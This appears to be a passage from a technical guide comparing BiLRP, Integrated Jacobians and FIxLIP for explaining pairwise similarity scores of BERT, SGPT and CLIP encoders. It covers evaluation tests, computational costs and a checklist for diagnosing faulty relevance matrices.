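Vasileiou and Eberle designed a similar test for transformers. They fine-tuned a BERT encoder to predict how many nouns and proper nouns two sentences have in common, using the sentence pairs of their main benchmark. The correct explanation links each noun to the same noun in the other sentence and gives every other pair a score of zero.

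| Method | ACS |
|---|---|
| Products of token embeddings | 0.67 |
| Hessian × Product | 0.62 |
| BiLRP | 0.81 |

The products of token embeddings mostly linked identical words, whether or not they were nouns. Linking identical words is enough to reach 0.67, because every correct link joins two identical words, so this test has a narrower useful range than the digit test. Hessian × Product was much more selective for nouns, but it also produced many negative scores and did worse than the embedding products.

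Gamma produced the gain in the digit test, but the gain from 0.62 to 0.81 came from the special rules for transformer layers, without gamma. Neither experiment tests LRP-gamma in a transformer.

The encoder also learned its task less well than the digit encoder did. Its mean squared error on the test sentences was 0.87, so it typically missed the count by almost one noun, though the rank correlation with the true count was still 0.89. When the encoder miscounts, the table of shared nouns is the correct explanation of the true count but not of the encoder's output.

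Even if the count were perfect, the table might not include every word that contributes to a match. English words such as "run" can be nouns or verbs, and BERT has to use the neighbouring words to tell them apart. An article in front of "run" may therefore contribute to a match, although the correct table gives it zero. BiLRP with fixed attention weights also ignores the article's effect on those weights, so BiLRP and the table could agree partly because both leave out this effect.

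### Adding words back in order of relevance

Real similarity tasks have no table of correct pairs. Vasileiou and Eberle therefore ranked the tokens of each sentence by relevance and tested whether the top tokens mattered most to the encoder:

1. Add up each token's scores over all tokens of the other sentence, which gives one number per token.
2. Replace the whole sentence with mask tokens. SGPT has no mask token, so there the filler was a token that stands for a space.
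3. Put the original tokens back in order of relevance, 4% of the sentence at a time.
4. After each step, measure the Euclidean distance between the embedding of the partial sentence and that of the full one.
5. Repeat the procedure for the other sentence and average the results.

A good ranking brings the embedding close to its final position after a few tokens, so a smaller area under the distance curve is better. Embeddings from different encoders differ in scale, so areas can be compared only within a row.

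| Encoder and data | Random order | Token embeddings | Hessian × Product | BiLRP | BiLRP against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, main benchmark | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 | −24% |
| mBERT, main benchmark | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 | −20% |
| SBERT, main benchmark | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 | −16% |
| SGPT, main benchmark | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 | −7% |
| BERT, biomedical | 9.63 | 9.66 | 9.72 | 7.55 | −22% |
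| mBERT, biomedical | 6.58 | 6.38 | 6.42 | 5.34 | −19% |
| SBERT, biomedical | 15.59 | 15.43 | 15.77 | 13.36 | −14% |
| SGPT, biomedical | 23.67 | 23.29 | 23.30 | 22.28 | −6% |

BiLRP had the smallest area in all eight rows, and Vasileiou and Eberle report that its lead over every other method was statistically significant in each row. For BERT and SBERT, Hessian × Product was no better than a random order. BiLRP's lead was smallest for SGPT, the only encoder that ran without the special rule for activation functions. The missing rule may be part of the reason, but SGPT also differs from the others in architecture and training.

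These results say nothing about the pairs. The ranking uses only the row sums and column sums of the matrix, which two backward passes can produce without BiLRP. In the example network from the earlier sections, the matrix [15, −8; −12, 10] has row sums 7 and −2 and column sums 3 and 2. So does the matrix

[4.2, 2.8; −1.2, −0.8]

The product of two one-sided heatmaps contains no information about which features match, yet it would get exactly the same result in this test.

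The test measures the distance between the embeddings of a partial sentence and its full version, not the similarity score. The other sentence affects only how the tokens are ranked. Suppose one sentence mentions a dog on a beach and the other a dog on a sofa. The word "beach" may move the first embedding a long way while adding little to the similarity, so a ranking that put "beach" first would do well. Half-masked sentences are also unlike the encoder's usual input.

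### Removing one word from each text

Testing a pair requires changing both inputs. Remove word i from x and word i' from x', and compare the four similarity scores with and without each word. The part of the change that belongs to the pair is

D_ii' = y(x, x') − y(x without i, x') − y(x, x' without i') + y(x without i, x' without i')

For a dot product this simplifies to

D_ii' = ⟨φ(x) − φ(x without i), φ(x') − φ(x' without i')⟩

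An encoder therefore needs only one forward pass for each full text and one for each shortened text. Computing D for all 400 word pairs between two 20-word sentences takes 42 passes.

In the example network, with x = (1, 1) and x' = (3, 2), setting one feature at a time to zero gives D = [7, −3; −7, 3]. The LRP-0 matrix [15, −8; −12, 10] and the LRP-gamma matrix [6.6, −1.6; −2.4, 2.4] both match D in the sign of every entry and in the order of the entries from largest to smallest. The sizes differ, and the entries of D add up to 0 while those of each LRP matrix add up to 5, so a comparison should use signs and ranks.

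D has weaknesses too. For example, if a word occurs twice, removing one copy may barely change the similarity score, and D then understates a real match. But D doesn't depend on propagation rules, so if D and BiLRP disagree on the strongest pairs, that is a good reason to recheck the rules.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compares LRP scores for single inputs with the effect of leaving out one token at a time. The scores agreed much better with that effect when relevance passed only through the token signals and not through the softmax, especially in the middle and later layers. Vasileiou and Eberle's version of BiLRP passes relevance this way by treating the attention weights as fixed, so the result supports that choice.

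Replacing a word avoids the unnatural inputs that removal creates. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Möller and co-workers swapped one object in a caption for a plausible wrong one. On the COCO photo collection, the caption's similarity to the picture fell in 95.2% of cases, and the attribution score between the changed word and the region of the original object also fell in 95.2%. On a second collection, the figures were 89.1% and 74.1%. This experiment tests a particular pair of features and would work unchanged for BiLRP, although nobody appears to have used it that way.

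### Integrated Jacobians

The pair scores in that experiment came from Integrated Jacobians, the main alternative to BiLRP. Möller and colleagues introduced the method for text encoders in 2023. It needs a reference input r for x and r' for x', for example a row of padding tokens. For each embedding dimension it averages the encoder's slopes at N points on the straight line from the reference to the real input. Writing J_mi for the average slope of dimension m with respect to feature i, the score of a pair is

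A_ii' = (x_i − r_i) · (Σ_m J_mi J'_mi') · (x'_i' − r'_i')

For a ReLU encoder without biases and a reference of zero, the slopes are constant along the line from the reference to the input. Integrated Jacobians then gives the same scores as Hessian × Product and BiLRP with gamma = 0. In the example network, all three return [15, −8; −12, 10].

The two methods differ more in a transformer. Integrated Jacobians use the model's true gradients, so a word can receive credit for changing the attention weights, which is impossible when those weights are held fixed, as in BiLRP. But the points on the integration path are mixtures of padding and text that did not occur in training, while BiLRP uses only the activations of the real input.

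As N grows, the entries are guaranteed to add up to

y(x, x') − y(r, x') − y(x, r') + y(r, r')

The 2023 version removes the last three terms by subtracting the reference's embedding from every embedding. The total then equals the similarity score, apart from a numerical error that is easy to measure. But this changes the encoder. The subtraction alters all scores and makes the reference's embedding zero, for which cosine similarity is undefined, so the researchers switched to the dot product and fine-tuned the encoder again.

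For their best encoder, the rank correlation with human ratings (times 100) fell from 87.6 to 85.9 when they compared the embeddings by cosine. But the explained score is the dot product, and its correlation was only 82.6. For a RoBERTa model without earlier training on sentence similarity, the correlation by cosine fell more, from 86.1 to 77.7.

The later version for CLIP leaves the encoder unchanged. It uses a black image and padding tokens as references and assumes that the three reference terms are close to zero. A user can check this assumption with a few forward passes. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, the approximate scores correlate well enough with the exact ones.

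An exact total still doesn't show that the shares are right, and neither does conservation in LRP. Möller and colleagues call their attributions "provably correct", but they prove only that the sum is exact. A different reference or a curved path would give different shares with an equally valid total.

The other drawback is the amount of computation, because the N points multiply the number of backward passes. The survey omits this factor and lists both methods as needing two passes per embedding dimension. The number of points needed depends on the encoder. At 2,500 points, one RoBERTa-based encoder had an error of only about 0.01 at the input layer, while an equally deep MPNet encoder was still far from accurate there. Users often explain the score in terms of a late layer instead, which takes fewer points. At that depth each token's representation has absorbed information from its neighbours,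 so a link between two positions isn't strictly a link between two words.

Möller and colleagues also measured how much of a score the strongest token pairs account for. Over 1,000 sentence pairs, the top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. They had to include at least 78% of all token pairs to bring that deviation below 5 points. These figures are for Integrated Jacobians, but any display that draws only the strongest lines may misrepresent the score in the same way.

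Users of the method disagree about negative scores. In the CLIP study, scores between a word and the wrong object in the picture were negative in 65.6% of cases, which the researchers read as the encoder penalising a mismatch. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) used the same method to predict where people look in a picture while they hear a sentence. It treated negative scores as unreliable and set them to zero, which gave the best predictions. For BiLRP, the sign of D is one way to check whether a strong negative entry reflects the encoder.

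### Interaction scores from game theory

Baniecki and colleagues compute pair scores without looking inside the encoder. Their method, FIxLIP, treats the image patches and caption tokens as players in a game. A random mask keeps each player with probability p and hides the others, and the similarity of the masked picture and caption is the outcome. After many masks, a regression fits the outcomes with the formula

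score of a mask ≈ constant + one term per visible token + one term per visible pair

The pair terms are weighted Banzhaf interactions. They are similar to D averaged over many inputs in which other tokens are also missing. They cover pairs within the picture, pairs within the caption, and pairs between the two. A high p gives more weight to inputs with few missing tokens, which the encoder handles more normally.

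The terms are chosen to fit the masked scores as closely as possible on average. The interactions also satisfy some standard conditions. For example, a token that never affects the outcome receives zero. But the terms may not add up exactly to the similarity score of the complete inputs.

Fitting the formula exactly for a CLIP model with 196 patches and 30 tokens would take 2²²⁶ masks. Baniecki and colleagues instead sample masks for the picture and the caption separately, encode each masked version once, and combine every masked picture with every masked caption. About 1,450 masked versions of each give the two million scores they used. The regression is also large, because the 226 patches and tokens form 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues suggest keeping only the 72 most important patches and tokens, which form 2,556 pairs.

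Integrated Jacobians did better than FIxLIP in the first of three tests, and FIxLIP did better in the other two. The first test used an image made of four pictures and measured whether positive scores linked each word to its own picture and negative scores linked it to the others. A random explanation gets 0.25. With four objects in the caption, Integrated Jacobians scored 0.92, FIxLIP scored up to 0.86, and Shapley values, which score tokens one at a time, scored 0.37.

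In the second test, the researchers used the scores to choose which tokens to keep and which to delete. FIxLIP did clearly better, and Integrated Jacobians failed to rank the tokens properly. They suspect this is because Integrated Jacobians contain only pairs between the two inputs and leave out the effects of single tokens and of pairs within one input. BiLRP has the same restriction, so it would probably be at a disadvantage in this test, particularly where features within one input interact.

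In the third test, they hid random sets of tokens and checked whether each explanation ranked the resulting similarity scores correctly. FIxLIP did best again, while rival attribution methods reached a rank correlation of only about 0.5. The test favours FIxLIP because its regression is fitted to the same kind of score.

No study described here tests BiLRP against either alternative on the same encoder. The CLIP study compared Integrated Jacobians with three other methods, Baniecki and colleagues used Integrated Jacobians as their baseline for pair scores, and the 2025 survey compares the approaches without testing them. The survey recommends BiLRP for dense embeddings when the user doesn't want to constrain the encoder, and the exact version of Integrated Jacobians when the user needs a measure of error. It also advises treating the methods as independent pieces of evidence, since none is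 guaranteed to be faithful.

| | BiLRP | Integrated Jacobians | FIxLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the scores | LRP at the real inputs | Slopes averaged between reference and input | Similarity scores of masked inputs |
| What the scores add up to | The score, if there are no biases | The score, if the reference terms are zero | The score, approximately |
| What the user must choose | A rule for each layer | References and number of points | Type of mask, p and number of masks |
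| Cost for one pair | 1,536 backward passes for 768 dimensions | 76,800 backward passes for 768 dimensions and 50 points | About 2,900 forward passes and a regression |

### Checklist for a suspicious matrix

Most faults in a BiLRP matrix leave a recognisable trace. Special tokens need the most care, because a large score for a separator marker can be correct. If an encoder averages its n final token vectors t_1, …, t_n, and n' vectors for the other text, the dot product of the two averages is

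y = (1 / (n n')) Σ_i Σ_i' ⟨t_i, t'_i'⟩

The separators' share of the score at the last layer is therefore ⟨t_sep, t'_sep⟩ / (n n' y), which can be computed directly from the forward pass. If this share is large, the encoder does compare separators, and deleting their rows from the matrix would hide this. Leaving separators out of the average creates a different score, which needs to be explained and tested against human ratings separately. If the share is small but BiLRP still assigns high relevance to the separators, that relevance reached them through attention in lower layers.

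| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The sum equals the number of embedding dimensions | Each pass started from 1 in software that passes relevance backward | Multiply the starting vector by the embedding |
| The sum is near 0 but the cosine is not | Ordinary gradients ran through the step that scales the embedding to length one, or through layer normalisation | Remove the scaling step and divide the matrix by the two lengths; hold the denominators fixed |
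| The sum is too large by a factor that grows with depth | Residual additions sent the full relevance down both paths | Use the proportional rule for additions |
| The sum misses the score by a moderate amount | Biases | Confirm with a copy of the encoder without biases, then report the gap |
| Dense red and blue noise | Gamma is 0 in the lower layers of a ReLU encoder, or a transformer layer still uses ordinary gradients | Raise gamma in the lower layers, or add the missing rule; divide the sum of absolute entries by the score to see whether cancellation falls |
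| Dense noise that moves with the projection seed | Too few projected dimensions | Average several projections, project to more dimensions, or compute the patches exactly with forward sweeps |
| Every entry averages out to about 0 over many seeds | The two inputs used different projections | Use one projection for both |
| Every patch has links to every other patch | The columns of the relevance factor are nearly parallel, often because gamma is too high | Compute the cosines between columns; lower gamma and use LRP-0 in the top layers |
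| Every patch has links to every other patch, but the columns differ | The encoder sums over positions, or the picture repeats one element many times | Compare the strongest links with D before changing any rule |
| Special tokens dominate | The encoder compares them, or attention moved relevance to them | Compute their share at the last layer, and state their total in the caption |
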